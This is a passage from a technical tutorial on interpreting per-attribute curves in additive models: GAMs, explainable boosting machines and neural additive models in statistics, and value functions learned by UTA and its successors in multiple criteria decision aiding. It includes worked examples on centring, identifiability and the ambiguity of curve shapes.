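# Reading per-attribute effects from learned additive models

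## How an additive model works and how its curves are read

An additive model scores a case, such as a patient, a loan applicant or a house, by applying a separate function to each of its attributes and adding the results to a constant. An attribute is one input of the model, such as age, price or blood pressure. Each function depends on a single attribute, so we can plot it as a per-attribute curve, with the attribute on the horizontal axis and the amount it adds to the score on the vertical axis. The curve's height at a case's value for that attribute is the attribute's contribution to the case's score. A model with ten attributes therefore consists of ten curves and a constant. People use such models in medicine, credit and other fields where someone is accountable for a prediction.

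Two research traditions use the same additive form but name its parts differently. In multiple criteria decision aiding (MCDA), analysts model how a person weighs up options. They call an attribute a criterion and its curve a marginal value function, and they learn the curves from that person's choices or rankings, often by linear programming. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use the form to predict a recorded outcome, such as whether a patient survived. They call an attribute a feature and its curve a shape function. Their version dates from Hastie and Tibshirani's *Generalized Additive Models* (1986), which let each attribute's effect follow a curve instead of the straight line used in the standard regression models of the time. One of its examples covered 306 patients who had surgery for breast cancer at a Chicago hospital, with curves for age, year of operation and number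 of affected lymph nodes. Later researchers kept this form but built the curves from many small decision trees (the explainable boosting machine, or EBM) or from small neural networks (the neural additive model, or NAM).

### The formula

A generalised additive model (GAM) with K attributes has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K)

The right-hand side is the score, a constant β₀ plus one contribution per attribute. On the left, E[y] is the expected outcome, and g is the link function, which converts it to a scale on which the contributions can be added. For a house price, g can leave the price unchanged, so the contributions are amounts of money. For a yes-or-no outcome, E[y] is a probability p, and a plain sum could fall below 0 or above 1. The usual link is then the logistic one, which replaces p with its log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). Log-odds can take any real value, and 0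 corresponds to a probability of 50%. A score s is converted back to a probability by 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

The log-odds scale keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. Another advantage, which Hastie and Tibshirani point out, is that the prior probability of the outcome enters only as an added constant. Suppose a disease is more common in one town than another, but attributes are distributed the same way among sick people in both towns, and likewise among healthy people. A modeller can then use the same curves for both towns and adjust only β₀.

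Adding 5 to one curve and subtracting 5 from another leaves every prediction unchanged. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, call this the most salient way in which the curves fail to be identifiable, that is, uniquely determined by the model's predictions. The standard solution is to centre the curves by shifting each one so that its average over the training data is zero, and adjusting the constant to compensate. In an example from Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, one model has a constant of 5, while another has a constant of 8 but two terms that are lower by 1 and 2. The two models make the same prediction for every case, but their plots match only after centring.

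Once the curves are centred, the constant is the average score, and a height of zero on a curve refers to that average. Converting the constant to a probability only roughly gives the base rate of the outcome. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2021) comes close to equating the two when it describes a positive contribution as raising the probability above the baseline for the class. Suppose half the cases score −4 and half score 0. The average score is −2, which converts to 12%, but the average probability is 26%.

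### One case by hand

In an invented model of whether a borrower will default, the constant is −2.0. For one applicant, the debt curve gives +0.8, the income curve −0.3, and the curve for recent credit applications +0.5. The sum is −1.0, so the predicted probability of default is 1/(1 + e^1.0), or about 27%. A person with the printed curves and a calculator can do the whole computation. The documentation of the most widely used EBM software, InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, describes each function as a lookup table whose entries the program adds up and passes through the link function.

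The effect of the +0.8 for debt on the probability depends on the rest of the applicant's score. If the other contributions cancel out, the score goes from −2.0 to −1.2 and the probability from 12% to 23%. If the constant and the other contributions add up to 0, the same +0.8 takes the probability from 50% to 69%. If the probability is already 95%, it adds less than three percentage points. In every case, it multiplies the odds by e^0.8, or about 2.2.

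So the common statement that an attribute's effect in an additive model does not depend on the other attributes holds only for the score, not for the probability. Some analysts plot the curve in probabilities with every other attribute held at its mean, as a set of lecture notes also titled *Generalized Additive Models* recommends. This plot is easier to read, but a reader at 95% risk who applies it to themselves will get the wrong number because it describes one typical case.

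### What a reader takes from a curve

A real curve helps here. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, modelled the risk of death among 14,199 pneumonia patients. Their curve for age lies at about −0.25 for patients under 50 and climbs to about 0.35 at 85 and over. A reader can take six things from a curve like this:

- Height is the contribution itself. At −0.25, the model gives a 40-year-old a quarter of a unit less for age than it gives the patients in its training data on average.
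- The difference between two points is the change in score when one value replaces another and everything else stays put. From 40 to 85 it is 0.60, which multiplies the odds of death by about 1.8. (This model also has some terms for pairs of attributes, age with cancer among them, and their effect comes on top.)
- Slope is the change in score per extra unit of the attribute, near a given value. A straight line has one slope to quote and a curve has none. Curves made from decision trees are staircases, flat on each step, so only the average slope over an interval is worth reading.
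- A turning point is the value at which the curve stops rising and starts to fall, or the reverse. It stays in the same place when the score becomes a probability, because the two always rise together.
- Curvature is whether equal steps along the attribute add more and more to the score, or less and less. Unlike a turning point it belongs to the scale: a straight line in log-odds is S-shaped in probability.
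- Range is the highest point minus the lowest, the most that this attribute alone can move any score. When Hsiao and colleagues predicted where an earthquake would make the ground slide sideways, their curve for the steepness of the site stayed between roughly −0.5 and +0.5, and they read steepness as a weak predictor.

Turning points are somewhat suspect because the modeller's choice of function can produce them. Hastie and Tibshirani show this with 157 records of heart-transplant patients. When they used a quadratic function of age, the risk fell at first and then rose. Their flexible curve was about level up to age 45 and then rose sharply. A quadratic cannot take that shape, so it dipped. The two fitted about equally well, and there was no way to tell from the records which was right.

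Of the six readings, the difference between two points is the most reliable, and height (with its sign) most often misleads, because the curves are centred. For example, a previous default might add 1.0 to a borrower's score compared with a clean record. If 5% of the borrowers in the data have a previous default, centring puts the heights at +0.95 for a default and −0.05 for a clean record. If half of them do, the heights are +0.5 and −0.5. The difference is 1.0 in both models, and their predictions can be identical because the constant absorbs the shift. The sign shows whether a contribution is above or below the average in the training data, so a 60-year-old may get a positive contribution for age in a model trained on students and a negative one in a model trained on nursing-home residents.

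A difference is also closer to what people usually want to know, which is how one applicant compares with another. Differences can still be unreliable when attributes are correlated, because part of a curve's shape can move from one attribute to another and leave the predictions nearly unchanged. Hastie and Tibshirani raised this concern in 1986, and centring cannot fix it.

To rank whole attributes, analysts usually compute an importance score, the average absolute distance of the curve from its own mean:

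importance of attribute j = (1/N) Σ |f_j(x_nj) − mean of f_j|

The sum runs over the N cases in the training data, and x_nj is the value of attribute j for case n. Zhang and colleagues credit this version to the paper that introduced NAMs, and note that other software uses the variance of the curve. In the previous-default example, the importance is 0.5 when half the borrowers have a previous default and 0.095 when 5% do, although the range is 1.0 in both cases. A low importance score can therefore mean that an attribute has little effect on anyone's prediction or a considerable effect on very few people's, and the curve is needed to tell which.

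### An exact description of the model

The central claim for additive models is that their curves are, as Agarwal and colleagues put it, "an exact description of how NAMs compute a prediction". They contrast this with methods such as LIME, which explain an already trained model that has no curves to plot. LIME fits a simple model, such as a linear one, to the complicated model's behaviour near a single case. SHAP, another popular method of this kind, divides a prediction among the attributes by averaging what each one adds when it joins different subsets of the others. Both methods summarise a more complicated computation, and the summary can differ from what the model does. An additive model needs no such summary because its contributions add up exactly to the score.

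The claim is correct, though more because of the model's structure than because it is plotted. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) proves that SHAP, applied to a purely additive model, returns the model's own curves if either the attributes are independent or SHAP is the "interventional" version, which fills in the left-out attributes without regard to the ones it keeps. In a test with the default approximate algorithm, the SHAP values for one attribute lay almost exactly on its curve. SHAP loses information when the model contains interactions, meaning that the effect of one attribute depends on the value of another, because no set of one-attribute curves can reproduce such a model.

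An exact description of an additive model can be long. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, so describing it fully takes 56 graphs. Some simple-sounding questions about additive models are also hard to compute, as *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proves. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant and wants to find the smallest set of the applicant's attributes that guarantees the refusal whatever values the others take. If each attribute has a short list of possible values, a computer can do this quickly by finding the highest and lowest points of every curve and adding them up. If the attributes are continuous and the curves are neural networks or boosted trees, there is no polynomial-time method unless P = NP, because even finding the highest point of one curve can be hard. Spline curves, which are made of joined cubic pieces, don't have this problem.

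These are worst cases, and a person looking at a printed curve can usually see where its peak is. Another result in the same paper is harder to dismiss. Computing what share of all possible applicants with the same debt and income would also be refused is intractable in general, even when every attribute has only a handful of values, though coarse rounding of the model's weights makes it manageable. The difficulty is in counting combinations across many curves, so looking at the curves one at a time does not help.

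### Three different questions

"What does age do?" can mean three things: what the model computes from age, how age and the outcome are related in the data, or what would happen to the outcome if somebody changed the attribute, which is possible for blood pressure but not for age. The curves show exactly what the model computes, but this exactness doesn't guarantee that they answer the other two questions correctly. Most of the disagreement over additive models comes from confusing these questions.

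A learned curve can cover values that never appear in the data. In the pneumonia model, the heart-rate curve is high for very slow and very fast hearts and changes little between 40 and 120 beats per minute. Caruana and colleagues found that no patient in the data has a recorded rate in that interval, because normal and unmeasured rates were all entered as 0, the value for 91% of the patients. The middle of the curve describes the model exactly, but it is not evidence about patients with normal heart rates, even though its shape looks sensible. For this reason, careful modellers print the density of the data underneath each curve and add error bars from repeated refitting.

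Having plenty of data does not guarantee that a model's curves are right about the data. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) trained several GAMs on the same criminal records and got similar accuracy but contradictory curves for race. Each curve described its own model exactly, but they could not all be right about the records. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model with one stable set of curves may be enough for automating a decision, where people mainly need predictable behaviour, but that a single well-fitting model is not a safe source of insight into the data.

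Marginal value functions are learned from a person's choices, so the corresponding question is whether the curve matches that person's preferences, including in choices they have not yet made.

The difference between two points on a curve shows how much the model's score would change if someone entered a different value, not what would happen to a patient whose value actually changed. The pneumonia model gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. Those patients did die less often in the records, but this was because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, so it would have been dangerous to send a new patient with asthma home based on the model's prediction.

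## Value functions learned from a person's choices

Decision analysts sometimes ask people directly for the numbers behind their preferences, such as how many extra minutes of commuting a spare room is worth. Most people find such questions hard. In *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding*, Hüllermeier and Słowiński (2024) mention that a 1967 review already listed twenty-four methods of estimating additive utilities, and take the number as proof of the difficulty. People are more confident about choosing than about explaining their choices, so analysts often collect a few judgements of the form "I prefer this flat to that one" and look for marginal value functions that reproduce them. Jacquet-Lagreze and Siskos (1982) introduced the best-known method of this kind, UTA (short for *utilités additives*), in *Assessing a set of additive utility functions for multicriteria decision-making*.

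### Preference independence

Some preferences don't fit any additive function. The main condition for one to exist is preference independence, which means that if two options have the same value on some attribute, the person can compare them without knowing that value.

Suppose a tenant compares flats by size, distance to the bus stop and whether there is a parking space. If both flats have parking, the tenant prefers a large flat far from the bus to a small one next to it. If neither has parking, the tenant prefers the small one next to the bus. An additive function would have to satisfy

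- with parking: u(large) + u(far) > u(small) + u(near)
- without parking: u(large) + u(far) < u(small) + u(near)

Parking contributes the same amount to both sides of each line, so it cancels, and no curves can satisfy both lines. Yet the tenant always prefers more space, a shorter walk and a parking space, other things being equal, so an analyst who checked one attribute at a time would find nothing wrong.

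If a tenant's preference for one attribute depends on another, the model can include bonus and penalty terms for pairs of attributes, as in an extension of UTA that Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe. Readers then have to interpret these terms as well as the per-attribute curves.

If preference independence and some more technical conditions hold, a person's complete preferences determine the curves up to a shift and a positive change of scale, a classical result recalled in *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues, 2026). But nobody ranks every possible option, and an MCDA analyst rarely has more than a few dozen judgements to work with.

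### The UTA method step by step

1. The person ranks some options that they know well, or compares some pairs of them.
2. The analyst takes the range of each attribute, usually from the worst to the best value among the options, and divides it into equal intervals. Within each interval the curve is a straight line. The unknowns are the increments, meaning the amount by which the curve rises over each interval. Ten attributes with five intervals each give fifty unknowns.
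3. No increment may be negative, so the curve never falls as the attribute gets better. (For price, "better" means lower.)
4. Every curve starts at 0 at the attribute's worst value, and all the increments together add up to 1. An option with the worst value on every attribute therefore scores 0, and one with the best value on every attribute scores 1.
5. Each comparison becomes a constraint. If the person prefers a to b, then U(a) ≥ U(b) + ε, where U is the total score and ε is a small positive number. If the person is indifferent, then U(a) = U(b).
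6. Every option in the comparisons gets two error variables, σ⁺ and σ⁻, neither of them negative. The constraints apply to the corrected score U(a) + σ⁺(a) − σ⁻(a), so that the problem has a solution even when the answers clash.
7. A linear program finds the increments that make the sum of all the errors as small as possible.

A value partway through an interval gets a proportional share of that interval's increment. Every score is therefore a weighted sum of the unknowns, so linear programming works here.

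If the smallest sum of errors is zero, at least one additive function of this form reproduces every answer. If it is above zero, the person may have contradicted themselves, their preferences may not be additive, or the curves may have too few pieces. Sobrie, Gillis and colleagues (2016), in *UTA-poly and UTA-splines*, give an example of too few pieces. Someone ranks the options (100, 0) and (0, 100) joint first, (25, 75) next and (75, 25) last. With one straight line per attribute, the tie forces both lines to end at 0.5, so all four options score 0.5. Cubic curves give them 0.5, 0.5, 0.46 and 0.33, which matches the person's ranking. An analyst who sees an error above zero should therefore try more flexible curves before asking the person to change an answer.

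A variant called UTADIS learns from class assignments instead of comparisons. The person sorts some options into ordered classes, such as "unsatisfactory", "intermediate" and "satisfactory", and the linear program fits the curves and the thresholds between classes. An option in the middle class has to score at least the lower threshold and less than the upper one, again with error variables. The assignments don't constrain the order of options within a class, so one assignment can constrain the curves less than a close comparison would.

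### Why a weight needs a range

Each UTA curve starts at 0, so its highest point equals its range, which analysts call the attribute's weight. Because the weights add up to 1, they can look like shares of importance, as in "price counts for two thirds of the decision".

Suppose a car buyer will pay €50 for each extra kilometre that a car can travel on one charge. The cars on the shortlist cost between €20,000 and €40,000 and travel between 200 and 400 km. Going from the worst price to the best is worth €20,000 to this buyer, and going from the worst distance to the best is worth €10,000. The weights are therefore two thirds for price and one third for distance. Now the dealer removes every car above €25,000, and the remaining cars still span 200 to 400 km. Going from the worst price to the best is now worth only €5,000, so the weights become one third for price and two thirds for distance,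 even though the buyer would still pay €50 for each extra kilometre.

An attribute's weight depends on the range of values on offer, so asking a buyer "how important is price to you?" can't supply a weight unless the question also says which prices are on offer. The trade-off, the rate at which the buyer exchanges one attribute for another, stays the same when the shortlist changes. When the curves are straight, this rate is the same everywhere, and the analyst can compute it from the weights and ranges together. When they bend, the rate at any point is the ratio of the two slopes there, and the weights alone don't determine it.

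### One ranking, three sets of curves

This example has three holiday flats and two attributes, comfort and location, each scored from 0 to 1. Flat A has the best comfort and the worst location (1, 0), flat B is halfway on both (0.5, 0.5), and flat C has the worst comfort and the best location (0, 1). The person ranks them A, B, C. Each row of the table describes a pair of curves, each made of two straight pieces.

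| Shape of comfort curve | Comfort at 0.5 | Comfort at 1 | Location at 0.5 | Location at 1 | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Concave | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Convex | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

All three rows reproduce the ranking without error, but they describe different people. The concave curve describes someone who wants a decent level of comfort and hardly cares about luxury, while the convex curve describes someone who finds a middling flat barely better than an uncomfortable one and thinks only luxury is worth having.

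The increments show why the ranking can't decide between them. Moving from A to B gives up the upper half of comfort and gains the lower half of location, and the person thinks this is a bad exchange. Moving from B to C gives up the lower half of comfort and gains the upper half of location, and this is a bad exchange too. So the ranking amounts to two inequalities:

- upper half of comfort > lower half of location
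- lower half of comfort > upper half of location

The shape of the comfort curve depends on how one half of the comfort range compares with the other, and neither inequality gives that comparison. Adding the two inequalities shows that comfort has a larger weight than location over these ranges, but the ranking establishes little else.

The shape of a value function matters because people draw conclusions from it. Ghaderi and Kadziński (2019), in *Accounting for Structural Patterns in Construction of Value Functions*, note that in choices under risk, analysts who assume expected utility usually read a concave curve as aversion to risk and a convex one as a taste for it. Marketing researchers use the curve to judge how buyers would respond to a change in a product. An analyst with the ranking A, B, C could report either aversion to risk or a taste for it, because a concave curve and a convex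 curve can both fit that ranking perfectly.

One more question might settle the matter. Let D have the best comfort and a middling location (1, 0.5), and let E have middling comfort and the best location (0.5, 1). The straight curves score D at 0.85 and E at 0.65, while the concave-comfort curves put E ahead, by 0.90 to 0.75. If the person prefers E, the upper half of location is worth more than the upper half of comfort. Together with the two earlier inequalities, this gives

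lower comfort > upper location > upper comfort > lower location

and every compatible comfort curve is then concave. If the person prefers D, the shape is still open, because both the straight and the convex curves agree with that answer. How much an analyst learns about a curve depends on which options the person happens to compare, and sometimes on what the answer turns out to be.

### Choosing one function or keeping them all

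UTA's linear program returns one solution even when there are infinitely many, and which one it returns can depend on the software. Later methods choose by a set rule. UTA-STAR averages several extreme solutions. ACUTA takes the analytic centre of the set of compatible functions, the point that maximises the product of the slacks in all the constraints. Another common rule takes the most discriminating function, which makes the smallest gap in value between a preferred option and the less preferred one as large as possible.

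These rules can select very different functions. For the ranking A, B, C, the most discriminating function gives comfort a straight curve ending at 1 and location a curve that stays at 0, so the flats score 1, 0.5 and 0. It ignores location, although nothing in the ranking suggests that the person is indifferent to it. The analytic centre has two straight lines, ending at about 0.79 for comfort and 0.21 for location. The lines are straight because the ranking constrains the two halves of each curve in the same way, so their straightness is not a finding about the person.

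Robust ordinal regression avoids the choice by using every compatible function. One option is *necessarily* at least as good as another if every compatible function scores it at least as high, and *possibly* at least as good if at least one does. A linear program checks whether a preference is necessary by searching for a compatible function that scores the other option strictly higher. If there isn't one, the preference is necessary. In the example, A is necessarily better than a flat at (0.5, 0.25), because that flat can't be better than B. D and E are each possibly better than the other.

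The method also does without breakpoints. Each curve can take any non-decreasing shape, with a separate unknown for every value that occurs among the options the person has compared. The analyst no longer has to make an arbitrary choice of breakpoints, but the set of compatible functions is larger.

Since many pairs usually remain undecided, analysts sometimes sample compatible functions at random and count how often one option beats another. If the sampling is uniform over the increments in the three-flat example, D beats E in five sixths of the functions, and the comfort curve is concave in exactly half. Treating five sixths as the probability that the person prefers D assumes that all compatible functions are equally likely, and the person has said nothing to support this.

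The usual response to undecided pairs is to ask the person more questions. To reduce the number of judgements needed, Li, Zhang and Pedrycz (2024), in *An incremental preference elicitation-based approach to learning potentially non-monotonic preferences*, choose each new question by how informative the person's classification of an option should be. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) also combines piecewise-linear curves with sequential questions, within a Bayesian model.

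Hüllermeier and Słowiński explain that MCDA, unlike most machine learning, does not assume that a person's preferences exist before the analysis. The person forms them while answering the questions, by seeing what their answers imply and revising those answers. On this view there is no hidden curve to recover, and a model succeeds if the person understands and accepts its recommendation. This is a reasonable description of how people make unfamiliar decisions, but it makes acceptance a weak test of a curve, because every row of the table above reproduces the person's ranking. A better test would be to show them several sets of curves that fit their answers, along with the choices where those curves give different recommendations.

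### Changing what the curves can look like

Other researchers have kept the single function and changed the family of curves. Sobrie and colleagues object to the kinks in piecewise-linear curves. Economists interpret the slope and curvature of a value function, but a sudden change of slope at a breakpoint the analyst picked for convenience has no meaning for the person. The group's UTA-poly method uses one polynomial per attribute, and its UTA-splines method smoothly joins several.

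The polynomial must not fall anywhere in the attribute's range, and linear constraints can't guarantee this without restricting it too much. Sobrie and colleagues use Hilbert's theorem that a polynomial in one variable is never negative if and only if it is a sum of squares. They apply a version of the theorem for intervals to the polynomial's slope, which gives a condition on matrices that semidefinite programming, a generalisation of linear programming, can handle. The largest problems in their experiments took about six seconds.

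The researchers tested the methods on eight artificial value functions, four with three attributes and four with five. They used each function to rank between 10 and 100 random options, learned curves from that ranking, and compared the learned and true rankings of 1,000 new options. Accuracy generally rose with the number of examples, the degree of the polynomials and the number of pieces, though the researchers warn about overfitting when there are many pieces. In a separate illustration with 100 holiday lets, the true curve for distance from home had two steps. A quadratic smoothed the steps away, while a polynomial of degree 10 followed them almost exactly.

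That illustration is encouraging, but the simulated family ranked 100 lets in order without a mistake, which would be hard for a real family. The main tests also scored rankings, and the three-flat example shows that a ranking can be right when the curves are wrong. Smooth curves don't remove the ambiguity either. Sobrie and colleagues acknowledge that the solution may not be unique, and their solver returns one from the middle of the set of possible solutions. Smoothness could make the problem worse, because a smooth curve looks more like a real finding than a jagged one does.

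A curve that can only rise is wrong for some attributes. In *Lexicographic optimization-based approaches to learning a representative model for multi-criteria sorting*, Zhang, Li and Yu (2024) give the examples of blood glucose, where both high and low levels are bad, and a firm's debt-to-asset ratio, where a very low value suggests that the firm makes poor use of outside money. Without monotonicity, the analyst doesn't know in advance where each curve is lowest and highest, so UTA's scaling no longer works. Zhang, Li and Yu first learn the curves without this scaling. They then subtract each curve's minimum and divide by the sum of all the curves' ranges, transforming the class thresholds in the same way so that every option stays in its class.

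Allowing non-monotonic curves lets more functions fit the same answers, so a careless answer that would have produced an error under monotonicity may instead produce a bend in a curve. Li and colleagues find that allowing these curves makes contradictions less common but doesn't eliminate them, as one would expect whether or not the bends are real.

Regularisation has the opposite effect. It adds a penalty for complexity to the sum of errors, most often a penalty on changes of slope between neighbouring intervals, so a curve stays straight unless bending it reduces the errors by more than it adds to the penalty. A straight curve is therefore poor evidence that the person's preferences are linear. Ghaderi and Kadziński use information from other people instead. They look for patterns across a group, such as a tendency for people who are unusually sensitive to changes at the low end of an attribute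 to be unusually insensitive at the high end, and use them when estimating each person's curves, which therefore partly reflect the group. In simulations and with real decision-makers, this greatly improved predictions of individual preferences. For predicting whole rankings, it helped most when each person had given little information.

### Which attributes did the person use?

UTA normally assumes that the person considered every attribute, which is doubtful when there are ten. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework*, add a variable for each attribute that equals 1 if the model uses it and 0 if not. When the answers are consistent, the program minimises

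p × φ + (number of attributes used)

subject to reproducing every comparison. Here φ is an upper limit on how much the increments of neighbouring intervals can differ, so it measures how far the curves bend, and p sets how much bending matters relative to using another attribute.

The example is a hypothetical car manufacturer choosing among ten suppliers described by ten attributes, with eight comparisons from an expert. When p is 10 or less, two attributes, green image and pollution, are enough to reproduce all eight answers. When p is between 20 and 180, the program adds green product innovation and the curves become nearly straight. When p is 200 or more, it uses four attributes and all the curves are exactly straight. The expert's answers are therefore compatible with both strongly curved preferences over two attributes and linear preferences over four. Anyone who interprets a bend in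 one of these curves as a fact about the expert is implicitly assuming which attributes the expert considered.

Zhou and colleagues then list every minimal set of attributes that can reproduce the answers, meaning a set with no superfluous attribute. There are 17 such sets when each range has five intervals. Every attribute belongs to at least one set, but none belongs to all of them. Pollution appears in 13, so they conclude that the expert probably considered it. Green image appears in only three, so they think it is one of the attributes the expert is least likely to have considered.

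This last inference is questionable. The three sets that contain green image are the only ones with two attributes, so by the simplicity principle behind the method, green image should be among the most likely attributes. Counting sets favours attributes that combine with many others, and how many they combine with depends on how the suppliers' scores happen to be distributed. The recommendation is more stable than the explanation, since ordinary UTA and the new method at three values of p all put the same four suppliers at the top, though they disagree on which is best.

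### Answers that fix the curves

Much of the ambiguity arises because an answer such as "I prefer A to B" gives only an inequality, and a set of inequalities usually has many solutions. A person who can say exactly when two options are equally good provides an equation. The two-piece curves in the three-flat example have four increments that add up to 1, so three suitable equations would determine them.

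An older method of direct questioning uses this to measure the shape of a curve. Suppose a car buyer would pay €5,000 to go from 200 to 240 km per charge, another €5,000 to go from 240 to 300 km, and another €5,000 to go from 300 to 400 km. If €5,000 is worth the same to the buyer each time, the three steps are equal in value. Each step is longer than the last, so the curve for distance is concave. These answers are direct evidence of the curve's shape, unlike the ranking of the three flats.

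Auriau and colleagues proved in 2026 that such questions can identify the curves of two people at once, even if the analyst doesn't know who gave which answer. In their example, one person is a commuter and the other often drives long distances. The analyst asks what price would make a car with 400 km per charge exactly as good as a €30,000 car with 200 km, and the answers are €34,000 and €43,000.

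The obvious difficulty is that every question adds an unknown assignment of answers to people, so n questions allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. The procedure keeps this under control as follows:

1. Breakpoints on two attributes divide the plane into rectangles, and inside a rectangle each person's trade-off is constant. The analyst looks for a rectangle where the two answers differ and calls one person α and the other β. This choice is arbitrary and does no harm.
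2. To learn the slopes on the next interval, the analyst asks one set of questions within a single rectangle and another that crosses into a neighbouring rectangle. Each set leaves two possible assignments.
3. Both sets have to give the same slopes for α and the same slopes for β. Only one combination of assignments passes this test, so the analyst knows whose answers are whose before moving on.
4. The analyst repeats this along both attributes, and then pairs each remaining attribute with one whose curves are already known.

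The proof needs strong conditions. There are exactly two people, and both answer truthfully and without error. Both have additive preferences with strictly increasing, piecewise-linear curves whose breakpoints the analyst knows beforehand. The analyst also chooses every question. Under these conditions, a finite number of questions is enough. Auriau and colleagues leave open what happens with three or more people or with arbitrary increasing curves, and they don't consider noisy answers.

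One proposed application is a supermarket learning the tastes of two groups of customers, but it would meet few of these conditions. Still, the theorem shows that mixing two people's answers doesn't by itself prevent an analyst from recovering their curves. It also shows how much an analyst loses by asking only for rankings, although people give rankings more easily and probably more reliably than exact prices.

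### Learning from thousands of examples

Thousands of examples from many people won't be perfectly consistent, and the analyst can't go back to ask about contradictions. Martyn and Kadziński (2023), in *Deep preference learning for multiple criteria decision analysis*, handle such data by expressing MCDA models, including the additive value function, as neural networks with up to five hidden layers. The components of each network correspond to parts of the MCDA model, so experts can still interpret them, and gradient descent learns the curves and class thresholds together. On benchmark problems, these networks predicted classes about as accurately as established methods, and some were more accurate. A related model, NN-MCDA, trains additive curves alongside an unrestricted neural network.

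Large datasets also call for a model of how people make mistakes. In the second part of their survey, Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe one in which a person says yes to an option with probability

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(U − β)))

where U is the option's value, β is the value at which the person says yes half the time, and γ measures how closely the answers follow the value. The log-odds of a yes are then γ(U − β). If U is additive, this is exactly a GAM with a logistic link, and its curves are the marginal value functions multiplied by γ.

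Because the curves are multiplied by γ, someone who cares a great deal about price but answers carelessly can get the same shallow price curve as someone who answers carefully and cares less about every attribute. Rescaling the curves so that their ranges add up to 1, as UTA does, removes γ and makes the two people's trade-offs comparable, but it also removes the information about how reliable their answers were.

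## Shape functions learned from recorded outcomes

An analyst who learns curves from recorded deaths, loan defaults or house prices often has thousands of cases but can't ask follow-up questions about any of them. The records are also noisy, since two patients with identical attributes can have different outcomes. The fitting method therefore has to separate bends that reflect a real relationship with the outcome from those due to chance. Most analysts use splines, boosted trees or neural networks for this, and the choice affects the curves' shape.

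### Splines and backfitting

A spline with enough cubic pieces could follow every accident of the data, so statisticians add a smoothness penalty and look for the curves that minimise

Σ (y − β₀ − f₁(x₁) − … − f_K(x_K))² + λ Σ ∫ f_j″(x)² dx

The first sum is the squared error over all cases, and the second is the squared curvature of all the curves. A very large λ turns every curve into a straight line, which has no curvature, while a small λ lets the curves follow the data closely. Software usually picks λ by estimating how well the curves would predict cases outside the training data.

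Backfitting, the classic procedure for GAMs, finds the curves one at a time:

1. Set the constant to the average outcome and every curve to zero.
2. Subtract the constant and all the other curves from the outcomes, and fit the first curve to what remains (the residuals).
3. Do the same for each of the other attributes in turn.
4. Go round again. Each time, throw away the old version of a curve and fit a new one to the residuals that the other curves leave.
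5. Stop when the curves no longer change.

For yes-or-no outcomes, an outer loop converts the outcomes to approximate values on the log-odds scale before each round. Modern spline software can skip the rounds and solve for all curves at once, because each spline is a weighted sum of fixed functions.

Penalised splines tend to produce gentle curves. If the risk of death jumps at some threshold, the fitted spline shows a ramp instead, because a jump would incur a large curvature penalty. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, argue that jumps are common, since water freezes at a particular temperature and lenders and doctors use cut-offs. They also found that some of the splines in a spam filter rose or fell steeply where there were hardly any emails, though with very wide confidence intervals.

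### Boosted trees and the EBM

Lou and colleagues replaced the splines with small decision trees. A tree that uses one attribute and has three leaves cuts the attribute's range in two places and assigns one value to each of the three intervals. Adding up thousands of these trees gives a staircase with many small steps. The EBM builds its curves in this way. In the version that Hsiao and colleagues used, the training goes as follows:

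1. Set the constant to the log-odds of the outcome in the training data, and every curve to zero.
2. Compute the residuals, the differences between the recorded outcomes and the current predictions.
3. Fit a tree with at most three leaves to the residuals, using only the first attribute. Multiply its values by a learning rate of 0.01 and add them to that attribute's curve.
4. Recompute the residuals and move on to the next attribute, until every attribute has had a turn.
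5. Repeat for up to 5,000 rounds, but stop once 50 rounds in a row bring no improvement on held-out cases.
6. Centre the curves.

Backfitting replaces a curve at every turn, whereas boosting only ever adds a small correction to it. The low learning rate matters when two attributes carry some of the same information. With full-sized steps, the attribute that went first would take all of the shared effect. With steps of 1%, the attributes take turns at it, so their order makes little difference. (This doesn't mean that the resulting split is the right one.)

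The software also repeats the training on several random resamples of the data, 16 by default, and averages the curves. The cuts fall in slightly different places each time, so averaging smooths the steps. The error bands on the plots come from the spread among the resampled curves.

Since February 2024, EBMs by default no longer take the attributes strictly in turn. Training now includes some smoothing and some "greedy" steps, which go to the attribute where the next tree would reduce the error most. On GitHub, a developer calls the mixture "semi-greedy" boosting. The documentation for InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* warns that the change may alter the curves, so an analyst who updates the software and refits the same records could get different curves. Setting one parameter to zero restores something close to the old behaviour.

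Tree size strongly affects error. In the 2012 experiments, boosted trees with 16 leaves fitted noise, so their average error on the regression problems was 36% higher than that of splines. Trees with two to four leaves, averaged over resamples, did slightly better than splines. Choosing the number of leaves separately for each dataset worked best, with an error 5% lower than that of splines in regression and 6% lower in classification.

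Despite those averages, steps seem to help a lot on a few problems and hardly at all on the rest. In classification, the error fell by a quarter on the spam data and by only 1% to 3% on each of the other five datasets. In regression, most of the gain came from predicting concrete strength and computer activity, and splines were slightly better on a music dataset.

### Neural networks and the NAM

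In a NAM, gradient descent adjusts the networks for all the attributes together, so there is no taking of turns.

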